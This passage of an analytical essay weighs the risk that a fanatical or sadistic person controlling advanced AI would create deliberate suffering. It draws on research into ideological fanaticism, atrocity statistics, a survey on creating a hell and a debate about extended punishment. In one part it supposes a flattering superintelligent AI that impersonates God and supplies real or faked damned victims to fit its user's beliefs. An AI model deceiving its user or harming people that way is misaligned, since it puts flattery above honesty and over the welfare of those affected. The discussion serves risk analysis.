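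Automation would also change which of these mechanisms a ruler needs. Rai and colleagues suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, this may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy for Jews, rather than increased Nazi officials' hatred of them. A ruler who doesn't depend on human guards, clerks or a compliant public has less need for such propaganda, or for euphemisms and the division of labour. Disengagement would still help a ruler ignore suffering, and AI could make that easier by never reporting it. But a ruler who thinks the suffering is right wouldn't need disengagement to avoid guilt.

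A moral motive is also easier to share than a sadistic one. To make an AI torture people for fun, a ruler would have to train it to do something almost everyone condemns. The same ruler could present punishing traitors as justice, and might find advisers and engineers who agreed. An AI that had learned its values from human writing might already accept part of the reasoning, since that writing is full of people who thought wrongdoers deserved to suffer.

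## Ideological fanaticism

An ideology can give millions of people the same enemies and convince them that it is right to hurt those enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and others, argues that Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism shared a way of thinking that drove most of the worst atrocities of the past two centuries, and that such thinking would be especially dangerous in someone who controlled advanced AI.

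### Certainty, hatred and violence

Fanaticism in this sense has three characteristics. First, fanatics are absolutely certain about both facts and morals. Their certainty usually rests on an authority that supposedly can't be wrong, such as a holy book or a leader, so they treat doubt as wicked. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer was always right, and a Khmer Rouge slogan claimed the same for the organisation that ran Cambodia. Second, fanatics divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". Third, they are ready to use any means, because someone who thinks that victory will bring paradise, and defeat the triumph of evil, can justify almost anything.

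Althaus and his co-authors think the most dangerous fanaticism requires certainty, hatred and a readiness to use any means. A "Bayesian Nazi", who believed in Nazism only as strongly as the evidence seemed to justify, could still change his mind. Someone who hates a group but refuses to use violence does the group little harm. They also say that without hatred there is no motive for mass harm. That claim goes too far, since a regime can starve millions with a policy it expects to help them, but it is more convincing for deliberate suffering. In the weight model, hatred makes the weights negative, certainty stops them from changing, and the readiness to use any means removes the rules that might have stopped the fanatic from acting on them.

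A person can hold strong convictions without being a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

Fanaticism also differs from totalitarianism, a system of government that controls nearly all of private life. A person can be a fanatic under any government, and without running one. Hitler set out his beliefs in *Mein Kampf* eight years before he took power, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" eleven years before the Russian Revolution. Althaus and his co-authors infer that fanatics create totalitarian states more than totalitarian states create fanatics. The distinction matters for AI because a fanatic with a superintelligent, obedient AI might not need a state.

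Dark traits such as psychopathy and sadism are distinct from fanaticism, although many fanatical leaders have had them. The serial killer Ted Bundy had no ideology, while some jihadists act from sincere conviction. People high in dark traits tend to be self-centred, whereas fanatics may die for their cause. Fanatics are also more likely to approve of their own wish to harm people, while many people high in dark traits seem to wish they were different.

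### What the death tolls measure

The historical data cover 116 events of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten worst events. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states.

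The second analysis sorts the deaths by motive and type of regime. It leaves out events with fewer than 500,000 deaths, which lowers the total from 266 million to 253 million. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 153 million of these deaths, or 60%. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million, or 69%, and non-fanatical actors for 40 million. The remaining 39 million deaths are not attributed to either kind of actor, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear.

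Fanatical actors in totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the deaths. Because fanaticism and totalitarianism overlap so much, the totals don't show whether the beliefs or the system of government did more damage. The argument that the beliefs came first has to be based on the biographies of people like Hitler and Lenin.

A "major driver" here means one of the few most important causes, so not all of the 174 million would have lived if nobody had been a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors note that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. For example, they split the Second World War into three entries, all classed as fanatical. Merging them would change the count from eight out of ten to six out of eight, with two places left to fill. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the original eight to seven. The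 starting date also excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people.

The biggest exclusion is accidental famine. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people, and famines in British India killed 25 to 30 million. Both are missing because nobody seems to have intended the deaths. (The data do include the famine in Ukraine in the 1930s, which Stalin apparently made worse on purpose.) How much this matters depends on how one would classify the famines. Taking 30 million deaths for each gives these results:

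| Famines added to the data | Share of deaths due to fanatical actors |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Great Leap Forward, as fanatical | 72% |
| British India, as non-fanatical | 61% |
| Both, classified as above | 65% |
| Both, as non-fanatical | 56% |

Fanatical actors are responsible for most of the deaths in every row, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exclusion. The exclusion also isn't entirely consistent, since the totals for the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, where records are poor, include deaths from hunger and disease.

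The death tolls leave out accidents because intentional deaths are better evidence of terminal motives, which will matter more as technology improves. But a regime that shoots suspected rebels may only want to be safe, and even one that wants a group gone for its own sake may not care whether the victims suffer. Death tolls are therefore a poor guide to how much suffering a ruler would want. Althaus and his co-authors used them because deaths are easier to count than misery, and they give North Korea as an example of what death tolls miss. Its government has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of its 26 million citizens live in misery, under the threat of prison camps where guards torture inmates.

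A list of atrocities also can't show how likely a fanatic in power is to commit one, because fanatics who gained power and killed few people don't appear on it. Still, most governments since 1800 have not been fanatical in this sense. If a small minority of fanatical governments caused most of the deaths, fanatics were probably much more dangerous than other rulers.

### How many people are fanatics?

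Althaus and his co-authors estimate that there are between 500 million and 1 billion fanatics, or 6–12% of the world's population. They reached this range by adding up rough figures for four kinds of ideology and allowing for overlap:

| Ideology | Estimated fanatics | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalism | 200–250 million | Surveys in 19 African countries suggest that 15% of Africa's Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. About 20% of American adults agree that God has called Christians to rule over all areas of American society. |
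| Radical Islam | about 400 million | Surveys in 39 countries suggest that about 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and 150 million think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified. |
| Extreme ethno-nationalism | 50–400 million | Good data are extremely sparse. |
| Radical communism | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers. |

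The main proxy is support for ideological violence, on the grounds that people who endorse it are usually also certain of their beliefs and full of hatred. This is the weakest step, because someone can reluctantly think that killing civilians is sometimes justified, as many people in Britain and America did when their air forces bombed German and Japanese cities. The American question about Christian rule doesn't even mention violence. The question about leaving Islam is a better proxy, because a person who wants the state to execute unbelievers probably has all three characteristics to some degree. But someone can endorse a rule they learned in childhood and still be horrified to see it carried out.

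Most of the surveys are also 10 to 20 years old. People may have exaggerated their support for violence, since a survey answer has no consequences for them, or hidden it out of embarrassment. A Gallup poll from 2008–2010 gives a similar total, with about 760 million adults saying that individuals or small groups are sometimes justified in killing civilians. It has the same weakness, so it supports the estimate only slightly. The surveys are good evidence that hundreds of millions of people approve of some kind of ideological violence, but not that all these people are certain, hateful and ready to do anything. They are even weaker evidence of how many would want their enemies to suffer for a long time, which Althaus and his co-authors investigated in a separate survey about creating a hell.

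The chance that whoever took over the world would be a fanatic may also differ from 6–12%. By the same account, fanatics clearly governed only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. None of them was close to leading in AI. But most fanatical rulers came to power through coups or revolutions, and AI could make coups easier. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that fanatics and malevolent people are only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but that the results would be far worse if they succeeded.

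### Conquerors without a cause

A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols, who killed on an enormous scale in the thirteenth century, just wanted an empire and didn't consider their enemies evil. Removing fanaticism, the reader argued, would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The reply quoted a footnote suggesting that Genghis Khan believed the supreme god Tengri had destined him to rule, and that he treated anyone who denied his right to world power as an enemy. The reader thought this was weak evidence, given how tolerant the early Mongol Empire was of other religions.

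I think the reader is right that the Mongols weren't fanatics in the relevant sense. But a better reply in the same discussion is that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. Such a ruler might kill everyone who resisted and then lose interest in the rest, or accept a deal. Their example shows that mass killing doesn't require fanaticism, but not that deliberate suffering on a huge scale would be likely without it.

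The reader proposed a different explanation for atrocities, an imbalance of power. In this view, ideology matters little, and the powerful would harm just as many people without it. The Mongols had a superior way of fighting, and European colonists had better weapons than the people whose land they took. A co-author replied that the United States was far stronger than any rival from about 1990 to 2015, a fairly peaceful period. One period is not much evidence that a large imbalance brings peace, and colonialism is a large counterexample. But any human takeover would involve an almost total imbalance of power, so the imbalance can't explain why one ruler would be crueller than another.

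### Indonesia and the liberal states

In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in a purge of suspected communists. Western governments that saw themselves as defenders of freedom encouraged the killing and supplied intelligence. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) writes that the United States heavily facilitated the killing, partly for ideological reasons. Theorists who look for danger mainly in Nazis, communists and religious extremists may therefore overlook people who think of themselves as reasonable.

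One reply is that the people responsible were fanatical anti-communists, who saw the Cold War as a struggle between good and evil that justified any means. On this view, they betrayed liberal principles, and those principles give us grounds to condemn what they did. But communists can say the same about Stalin. Defenders of liberalism answer that liberal states have courts, elections and a free press, so officials had to hide what they were doing, and the documents eventually came out. A Leninist party, they say, gets rid of such checks on purpose.

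That is a good argument for liberal government, but it is little reassurance about a human takeover. Someone who had seized control of the world would not have to deceive a legislature or fear the press, whatever principles they claimed to hold.

The reply also risks making the theory true by definition. If we call people fanatics because they took part in a massacre, then of course fanatics commit most massacres. To test the theory, we would have to classify leaders by what they said and did beforehand, without knowing which of them went on to kill.

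### Killing for security

Leader Maynard argues that people need an ideology to believe that massacring civilians is a sensible way to achieve a practical goal. He thinks scholars have misunderstood ideology's role in mass killing. Many assume that ideological killers pursue a utopia or act out of extraordinary hatred. Sceptics reply that few perpetrators are true believers, and that leaders kill to win wars or stay in power while their subordinates follow orders. Leader Maynard agrees with the sceptics that mass killing usually has a practical aim.

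The Armenian genocide is one of his examples. During the First World War, Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. The vast majority of Armenians didn't, and the government had milder ways to prevent a rebellion. Other European empires had similar fears about their minorities and didn't try to annihilate them. So fear alone can't explain the genocide, which looked necessary to Ottoman leaders because of what they believed about Armenians.

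Leader Maynard calls the people who promote such killing security hardliners. They describe civilians as a threat, accuse them of serious crimes and deny having anything in common with them. They present the killing as a tough soldier's duty, promise that it will bring great benefits and insist that there is no alternative. These arguments don't depend on a vision of a perfect society. Leader Maynard finds the same reasoning in the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, which he considers unjustified but not morally comparable to the Holocaust. He even sees Stalin's terror as mainly an effort to protect the Soviet state from perceived threats.

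This account explains Indonesia better than one that starts from utopian zeal. It also undermines the inference from intentional killing to terminal motives. If most regimes killed because they felt threatened, many of the 174 million deaths are weak evidence of what their rulers would have done in complete safety. But the hardliners often claim that the victims are guilty, and a ruler who believed this could stop fearing the victims and still want to punish them.

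Leader Maynard's research also gives a reason to worry about true believers, although he finds that most perpetrators aren't among them. Many are half convinced, and others go along because everyone around them acts as if the ideology were true. Such people matter because mass killing has always needed a large coalition. A ruler with obedient AI would not need that coalition, so the convictions of the few people at the top would matter far more. Leader Maynard thinks true believers play a role especially among political elites.

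### Could longtermism produce fanatics?

Many people who worry about fanatics with AI are longtermists, who think improving the distant future should be a key moral priority. Their own ideas could also be dangerous. *Democratising Risk* describes an influential way of thinking about existential risk, in which an advanced civilisation could contain so much value that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent its loss, even through exceptional actions. Someone certain of this might think a coup or a war was justified. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that effective altruism, a movement closely linked to longtermism, could become fanatical.

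The longtermist argument gives people a reason to use extreme means, but it doesn't divide humanity into good and evil camps. Many longtermists are also uncertain about what is valuable, which is why some want humanity to reflect for a long time before making irreversible decisions. A longtermist who had lost that uncertainty might well kill or oppress people for the sake of the future, but would usually have no reason to torment them. The danger would be greater if the longtermist also believed in retribution, because anyone who delayed a future of trillions of happy people could look like the worst criminal in history.

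### Fanatics after reflection

A fanatical ruler might not give up the ideology after learning more, because a fanatic may see changing their mind as a temptation to resist. This is a problem for some proposals to have AI serve what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, instead of what they want now. These proposals assume that people want new information to change their minds, but someone whose ideal is to be more devout could ask the AI to help them become so.

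Althaus et al. imagine the leader of a theocracy who gains control of superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to do what is best for him might spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, suggested that terrorists capable of building an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to have it improve on their values. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a fanatical group could steal the technology, and that past regimes built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming wiser.

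Many fanatics reform, and even strong believers in conspiracy theories have become less convinced after conversations with GPT-4. Leader Maynard argues that people's values change slowly but that their picture of the facts can change quickly. In Myanmar, for example, a local official who supported the persecution of Rohingya Muslims had never met a Muslim and relied on Facebook for what he considered true information. If false beliefs produce the hatred, correcting them might remove it. But a ruler would first have to want an AI that told unwelcome truths, and certainty makes people less likely to want one.

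*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* counts fanaticism as a danger alongside malevolence, partly because fanatics may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. They could reflect for years and still want to make wrongdoers suffer.

### No compromise, and no upper limit

People with different values can often make a deal. If one group wants happiness and another wants wisdom, they can create a society of happy, wise people. A Nazi who wants there to be no Jews can't make such a deal with Jews, because no arrangement satisfies both. Fanatics may also regard any bargain as a betrayal. In 1995 Yigal Amir assassinated Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin for being willing to give up land that Amir thought God had promised to the Jews.

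Abundance might not help much, because fanatics refuse to settle disagreements about what people value for its own sake. Althaus suggests that when nobody needs a job or worries about prices, the remaining disagreements will be more about such values.

Selfish desires are also easier to satisfy than moral ones. Most people would probably be content with a galaxy or two, but someone who thinks justice requires punishing every sinner has a reason to keep looking for sinners. A sadist who wants to watch each victim can torture only a limited number, while a fanatic can think that more punishment is better even if he never sees it. If the fanatic counted digital minds as heretics, or made copies of old enemies, the number of victims would depend mainly on the available computing power.

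For this reason, fanatics might not need to rule the world to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Althaus and his co-authors think that controlling 1% of the accessible universe could be enough. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill floated the idea of dividing the universe equally among everyone alive, which he thought might give each person about a thousand galaxies. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, a single fanatic would own 100 trillion. MacAskill now seems more pessimistic about such proposals.

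Other people might be unable to stop a fanatic from using this share for torture. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its weapons deter stronger countries from intervening. If star systems are also easier to defend than to attack, a small power could survive indefinitely. Its neighbours might also doubt that the victims were conscious, or think they had no right to interfere. Althaus and his co-authors therefore want the powers that divide up space to agree beforehand on a law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any sentient being that hasn't consented to it.

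## Belief in eternal punishment and its possible imitation by technology

Christianity and Islam, with about 2.4 billion and 2 billion followers, have long traditions of teaching that some people will suffer forever after death. No human has ever been able to punish anyone that way, but a ruler with advanced AI might be able to if digital minds can suffer. People who believe in hell don't necessarily want to build one, though, and some people who don't believe in hell say it ought to exist.

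### Why a short life of sin might deserve endless punishment

A person can commit only a lifetime of sins, so an endless punishment seems to break the rule that punishment should fit the crime. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas answered that an offence is worse the greater the person it offends, so striking a king is worse than striking a neighbour. God is infinitely great, he argued, so an offence against God is infinitely serious and deserves infinite punishment. Because human beings can't feel infinitely intense pain, the punishment has to be infinitely long.

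Aquinas also gave a reason for eternal punishment that doesn't depend on God's rank. He thought that a grave sin destroys the sinner's love of God, that nobody can recover this love after death, and that sinners deserve punishment for as long as their guilt lasts.

Critics reject the comparison with the king. Few people today think a thief deserves a longer sentence for robbing a duke, and even if the victim's rank matters, it needn't increase the deserved punishment without limit. Sinners can't injure God, and many don't know whom they are offending. The argument also seems to imply that a liar and a mass murderer deserve the same sentence. Defenders reply that two endless punishments can differ in severity, and some add that the damned keep sinning in hell and so keep earning more punishment. But justifying endless punishment by continued sin gives up the original claim that a finite life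 of sin deserves it, and implies that the punishment would end if the damned stopped sinning.

A ruler who took Aquinas's first argument seriously would never conclude that an offender had suffered enough. However, the argument applies only if the victim is infinitely great, so it would not justify endless punishment for treason unless the ruler thought betraying the state was also a sin against God.

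*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes Aquinas's claim that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, which makes their own happiness more delightful. Aquinas explains in the same discussion that they rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, rather than enjoying the suffering itself as a sadist would. Someone who feels this way doesn't want to hurt the innocent, but can watch endless torment with a clear conscience.

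In the Quran (4:56), God replaces the skin of those who reject his verses whenever the fire has burnt it through, so that they keep tasting the punishment. Torturers have never been able to renew a victim's body in this way, but someone who kept a backup of a digital mind could restore it as often as they liked.

Some texts also put a very large share of humanity in hell. Two sayings of Muhammad in the *Sahih al-Bukhari*, a collection that Sunni Muslims rank second only to the Quran, put the ratio of the damned to the saved at about a hundred to one and a thousand to one. (In the second, Muhammad reassures his alarmed listeners that nearly all the damned will come from Gog and Magog, peoples associated with the end of the world.)

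Many believers reject endless torment or think that few people will suffer it. Christian universalists believe that God will eventually save everyone, and annihilationists believe that the unsaved will cease to exist. Both views have wide support among scholars and laypeople. According to the European Academy of Religion and Society's *Fire and brimstone*, Christian theologians today generally understand hell as the logical consequence of rejecting union with God. If they are right, people bring hell on themselves, and a torturer could not imitate it. In a Pew survey reported by Christianity Today (2021), a quarter of American evangelicals and most mainline Protestants and Catholics said that followers of other faiths could reach heaven. Sunni theologians have traditionally taught that sinful Muslims eventually leave hell, and Sufis put mercy above retribution.

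Buddhists and Hindus also believe in hells, called Naraka, but nobody stays in them forever. Sinners suffer until they have used up their bad karma, which can take an immense time in some Buddhist texts. Their suffering is a natural consequence of what they did and doesn't happen because a judge wants it. A ruler who copied Naraka could still cause a horrifying amount of suffering, but these religions would give the ruler no example of someone who punishes because suffering is good.

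### Asking people whether they want a hell

Althaus and his co-authors thought it far-fetched that anyone would want to create a hell, until they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their quality criteria. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a 7-point scale, and a rating of 5 or more counted as agreement.

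Many respondents agreed with one statement but contradicted it in other answers, so Althaus and his co-authors relied on a stricter combined measure. It counted only respondents who agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement | Agreed: US, UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Met combined measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Met combined measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
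|---|---|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever. | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could. | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the 1,084 respondents thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the figure at 7% or more.

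Althaus and his co-authors excluded about 65% of respondents. They dropped people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped anyone whose estimates of how many people deserve an extremely happy life and how many deserve eternal pain added up to well over 100%. These rules are sensible, and weaker and stricter ones gave similar results, though respondents in a stricter sample of 748 were somewhat less punitive. But people who answer a long questionnaire carefully may differ from those who don't. This problem is worst in Pakistan, where only 13% of the sample remained. Of those remaining, 51% wanted to create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

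Careless clicking can't easily explain the totals. Someone answering at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in 11, so they would meet the combined measure less than 4% of the time. Someone who always picked the most extreme answer would meet it much more often, although the check on percentages would catch some of these people.

The measure also leaves out some alarming views. A respondent who wanted eternal torment for one person in ten thousand would fall below the 1% threshold, but would still want it for 800,000 people.

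The differences between countries are less reliable than the overall finding. The British and American figures for single statements came from one recruitment company, Prolific, and those for the other four countries from another, Positly, so some of the gap may reflect who signs up with each company. In the United States, 39% of the Prolific respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of the Positly respondents, which is closer to the share in the population. Professional translators worked on the questions, but words like "evil" and "deserving" may still mean different things in different languages.

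Even careful respondents may not have meant what they said. Althaus et al. suggest that some read the question as asking whether they were for or against evil people. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent, which is an instrumental motive. Agreeing with a statement also requires no sacrifice. But giving orders to a powerful AI might be just as quick and abstract as answering a survey. The crew that dropped the bomb on Hiroshima probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand.

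That reply makes survey answers that commit people to nothing more worrying, but the survey still isn't a forecast of what rulers would do. A ruler would have years to reconsider the order and could look at the results. Many people who would endorse eternal pain in a survey would presumably stop it after seeing a few minutes of it. The danger comes from rulers who would never look at the results, or who would see them and approve.

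The wish to create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, on a sadism scale that doesn't mention deserved suffering. It also correlated at between 0.26 and 0.37 with several statements meant to detect fanaticism, most strongly with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. So people with these traits are more likely to want a hell, but the links are modest. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would produce correlations like these even if the attitudes were unrelated.

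Even if nine in ten of the Americans and Britons who met the combined measure didn't mean their answers, more than one adult in a hundred would still want a hell. That is common enough to matter when one person may control the world, though the measure doesn't show whether people who seek power are more or less likely to hold this view.

### From belief to construction

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes several ways someone could go from wanting eternal punishment to creating it. Each starts from something that has already happened and then requires a large step nobody has taken.

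| Route | Precedent | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Making scripture come true | ISIS gave the Syrian town of Dabiq far more attention than its size deserved, because a saying of Muhammad places an apocalyptic battle there. | Believers decide that they should build the hell their scripture describes. |
| An AI that flatters its user | Chatbots tell people what they want to hear, and some users have developed delusions. | A superintelligent AI changes the world to match its user's beliefs. |
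| A new religious movement | In nineteenth-century China, a self-proclaimed messiah led the Taiping rebels in a holy war against "demons". | A new movement makes a digital hell one of its duties. |
| Secular hatred | Officially atheist regimes tortured supposed traitors in camps. | A regime torments digital copies of traitors without end. |

Believers who try to fulfil a prophecy usually believe they are obeying God. Some Christian Zionists, for example, support Israeli territorial expansion because they expect it to bring about the end times. A fanatic who found no hell in the universe might likewise conclude that the faithful were supposed to create it. But creating a hell would mean claiming God's role as judge of the dead, whereas supporting a state or fighting for a town is an ordinary political act.

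An AI could create a hell even if its user never asked for one. Suppose a theocrat's AI tries to give him whatever he expects to exist. It builds him a paradise and presents itself as God. His scriptures say that the saved can see the damned, so he looks for them, and the AI supplies them.

Current AI systems flatter people, partly because human raters reward agreement during training. But an AI that only wanted to satisfy the theocrat could show him convincing images of the damned in which nobody felt anything. It would need real victims only if it wanted his beliefs to be true, or if he could tell the difference. An AI willing to impersonate God would very likely also be willing to fake the suffering, so this route seems less likely to produce real suffering than it first appears.

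New religious movements are harder to predict. The Taiping rebels combined Christian ideas with Chinese ones, and more than 20 million people died in the war they started. A movement that formed after people learned to copy minds could have doctrines about copies that no existing church has considered. Its members might compete to prove their devotion by adopting harsher and harsher views. But most new movements stay small, and a movement would need both an unusual doctrine and control of powerful AI to imitate eternal punishment.

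The secular route requires the fewest new beliefs. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of punishing Hitler. He imagines paralysing Hitler, destroying his sight and hearing, keeping him alive with a feeding tube and a respirator, and giving him a painful cancer. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it. But in his fantasy, as in the Quranic verse about renewed skin, the punisher deliberately keeps the victim able to suffer. People who don't share Sapolsky's compassionate view might have less reason to refrain from acting on such a fantasy.

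### Would believers call it blasphemy?

Christians and Muslims generally believe that God created hell and reserves judgment of the dead for himself. Most would therefore regard a man-made hell as blasphemy, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has ever advocated one. A believer who is sure that God will punish the wicked also has no need to do so himself, so people who suspect that hell doesn't exist may have the most reason to build one.

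The survey is consistent with this. China and the United Kingdom, whose samples were mostly atheist or agnostic, had rates as high as those of more religious countries, and mostly Muslim Pakistan had one of the lowest. The samples are too uneven to conclude that religion makes no difference, but the results are evidence against religion being the main source of the wish. Althaus and his co-authors, however, consider the religious case more concerning overall.

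*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* answers the charge of blasphemy by arguing that the danger comes from people who misunderstand their religion, or who deliberately misread it to justify their own sadism. People have ignored the rule that judgment belongs to God before. The Bible reserves vengeance to God, yet Christian courts burned heretics. According to a former Iranian official cited in the paper, virgin prisoners in Iran were raped to prevent them from going to paradise. If that is true, the people responsible believed they could influence a decision that their religion leaves to God.

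These precedents make the reply plausible, but they fall well short of an attempt to create a hell. The courts that burned heretics claimed authority over crimes committed on Earth and left eternal punishment to God. A ruler who went further would have to overrule nearly every religious scholar, and perhaps an AI that had read all their work. Such opposition would probably restrain a church more than a dictator, because a church needs its members to agree on what it teaches.

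### Rebecca Roache and the thousand-year sentence

The closest thing to a public debate about man-made hells began with the murder case of four-year-old Daniel Pelka, whose mother and stepfather had beaten, starved and half-drowned him. In August 2013, an English court sentenced them to at least thirty years in prison. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate" and considered how technology might make it more severe.

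Prisoners who received treatment to stop ageing could serve hundreds of years. Changes to a prisoner's surroundings might make time seem to pass more slowly, and robot guards would remove the need to keep prisoners content for the sake of human staff. In the most extreme case, a computer could run an upload of a criminal's mind a million times faster than a brain, so that the upload would serve a thousand years in under nine hours. Roache doubted that this would ever be feasible, because it might be impossible to show that the upload was the criminal and not a copy.

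These ideas are meant to remove the limit that death places on punishment. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* quotes her as saying that many people seem to "get out of that punishment by dying".

The philosopher David Wallace replied under the post that anyone who wants harsher punishments could already use whips, racks and starvation diets. He said the British don't use them because they think it wrong for the state to cause so much suffering, even to people who have caused as much. Roache answered that she wanted to explore whether sentences could become more unpleasant while still being humane. Wallace's point seems right about a country with laws against torture, but a ruler not bound by such laws could use the new technology to make torture last longer.

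Most readers took the post as a proposal. The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* recounts that the Daily Mail wrongly described Roache as a scientist and that someone on Twitter compared her to the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele. Luke Davies's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014), published in Practical Ethics, argued that such punishments would amount to torture and that the law should prohibit them. In The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman complained that the post raised no ethical objection to its own ideas and that merely "considering" them worked as advocacy.

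In *The future of punishment* (2014), Roache denied endorsing any of the methods. She accepted in the comments that the first post had been unusually emotional and should have distinguished more clearly between presenting an idea and supporting it. She explained in *More cyborg justice* that she wanted to raise a problem for retributivists. They want punishment to be proportional to the crime, but humane laws forbid any punishment as bad as what Daniel suffered. If technology could make punishment more severe without making it inhumane, a pure retributivist would seem committed to using it. Roache is not a pure retributivist, and she suspects that people often call a punishment humane just because it is familiar.

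Proportionality also counts against eternal punishment. Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"* quotes an interview in which Ross Andersen asked Roache whether Hitler should stay in prison forever. She answered that even one life term for every person killed in the Second World War would add up to a finite sentence. Another concern in the interview is that a prisoner might become a different person over many centuries, in which case the state would be punishing one person for another's crime.

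Roache allowed one possible exception. If someone deliberately set up an experiment that could destroy the planet and all future generations, she could see that "supercrime" justifying an eternal sentence. This is a secular version of Aquinas's argument, in which the crime is against the whole human future instead of God.

The hostile reaction to Roache suggests that many people recoil from extended punishment, even of child murderers, once someone describes it in detail. This is somewhat reassuring after the survey, but people who write angry comments aren't a random sample, and those who approved had less reason to reply.

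Punishments might also become harsher without anybody deciding to make them so. The researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out in a comment on Roache's post that some courts already hand down sentences far longer than a human life. If treatment to prevent ageing became a right for everyone, including prisoners, they would live to serve those sentences in full.

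## How common malicious motives are among people who gain power

Most people don't want strangers to suffer, and most presidents, generals and chief executives are probably no different. If so, whoever took over the world would be unlikely to torment anyone for pleasure. The remaining risk depends on how rare the exceptions are and whether they are more likely than other people to gain power.

### Seth Herd's estimate

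The alignment researcher Seth Herd makes the optimistic case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.) Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and thinks the vast majority of people are, including most psychopaths. Herd also thinks powerful people have only modestly worse temperaments than average, and that they usually care for their children and pets, attempt charitable works, put their energy into beating rivals, and rarely torment individuals.

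Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people, and perhaps far fewer, are sadistic towards others in general. Such people are overrepresented among the powerful, so Herd puts the chance that a likely controller of advanced AI is "truly horrible" at 1–10%, and the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%. Herd admits that these judgments are very uncertain and found almost no other close analysis of the question. The estimates also depend partly on a separate claim that secure power makes people kinder.

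One reader objected that people who hurt others for a little profit or pleasure are evil, even if they would never accept a loss to do it. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler with ASI. The objection is fair as a moral judgment, but it mostly describes someone who cares almost nothing about other people's welfare. Such a ruler would have no reason to cause suffering that brought no gain, unless they enjoyed hurting people.

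Herd accepts that a truly horrible ruler would be an s-risk. A 1–10% chance of one is not very comforting, because even if only one ruler in a hundred were like this, that one could account for nearly all the deliberate suffering we should expect.

### What dictators were like

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are more worried about who gains power. They call people malevolent if they are clearly very high in at least some of the dark traits, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao gave similar instructions, and enjoyed watching torture and imitating the victims. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to Albert Speer, one of his ministers,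 he loved the film and watched it over and over.

Some of this evidence is second-hand, and the story about Mao's enjoyment comes from a biography that many historians of China have criticised for its use of sources. If the stories are true, though, they are better evidence of terminal motives than any death toll, because watching a film of dead enemies for the fifth time doesn't make a ruler safer.

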